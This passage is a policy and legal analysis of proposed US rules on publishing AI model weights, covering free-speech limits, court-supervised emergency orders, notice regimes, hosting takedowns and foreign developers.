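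A court could reasonably decide that publishing weights is partly protected speech and still uphold a narrow rule for models that tests show could cause mass harm. It should be much less willing to uphold a rule that requires approval for all advanced models and gives officials no clear standard for granting it. The constitutional argument therefore favours a targeted rule over general licensing, but it does not rule out required testing. A duty to publish test results raises the separate problem of compelled speech, as in xAI's challenge to AB 2013.

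### Safeguards for a licensing system

In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court described the safeguards that a licensing system for speech needs. The censor had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Courts might not apply every part of this test to a rule about dangerous software, but a law that met it would be easier to defend.

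FRONTIER's emergency orders only partly meet it. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, give written reasons, and state what would end the order. Because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", officials need not wait until someone is preparing an attack. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on preliminary grounds, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Together, the two orders could delay a release by about 135 days before any renewal, about as long as open models took to catch up with the best closed ones on AISI's short cyber tasks.

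Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not also have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

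He is probably right about safety, but the court's role is also the draft's best protection against a constitutional challenge. A better bill could combine the two approaches by letting the government pause publication for two weeks while it asks a judge for a longer order. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the judge would weigh both kinds of harm. By the same principle, an application under MONITOR would succeed automatically if officials neither approved it nor went to court by a fixed date.

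The encryption dispute also suggests an alternative to licensing. After 2000, people could publish most encryption source code without approval if they told the government where to find it. For weights, Congress could require notice 30 days before publication, along with a confidential copy and the results of hostile fine-tuning. Most developers would publish without needing permission, and officials would have time to seek an order in the rare case that justified one. FRONTIER's report would come too late for officials to do this, because the developer can publish it on the day of release.

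### Copies online and developers abroad

Even a lawful order may fail if others have already published the same thing. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Weights spread faster than magazine articles, and a copy works exactly like the original.

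FRONTIER addresses part of this problem. An emergency order covers modified versions of the model's weights, including fine-tuned ones, unless the order provides otherwise. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. The stranger in the hospital example acted alone, so the order would apply to the modified model without binding the person who made it. A hosting site that distributes the model for the developer might be bound once it knows of the order, but a cloud company renting computers to an unrelated user probably would not be.

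Congress could name hosting sites and cloud companies directly and require them to remove a model within a day of receiving an order. These orders would work much better against the largest models, which need rented hardware, than against models that fit on a laptop, so officials would need to consider each model's size as well as its danger.

Export controls are even weaker once weights are public. American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can already get without restriction, and the AI Diffusion rule also exempted open-weight models. To control publication itself, the Commerce Department would have to require an export licence to post weights online, which is very close to what it did to Bernstein.

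The United States can't easily control the first release of a foreign developer's model. FRONTIER covers any company operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer that offers weights to Americans. But the penalty for a large developer that fails to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI could treat that as a minor expense, even if American courts could collect it. The $1 million daily penalty for breaking other duties is a stronger threat, but only to companies with assets or customers in the United States.

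The best way to get foreign models tested is to make access to American customers depend on it, as MacCarthy proposed. Congress could require American cloud companies to offer a very capable foreign model only after its developer or someone else has had it tested. If the developer refused, the host could pay for the test, since the weights are public. This would protect ordinary American users from an untested model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using one.

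A delayed start could undermine any of these powers. Hashim and colleagues report that most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed models in cyber abilities by four to seven months. At that rate, open models would match the best closed models available at enactment within four to seven months, which is 11 to 14 months before SAFE's routine tests began. During that period, officials would depend on emergency orders for models that the law did not yet require anyone to test.
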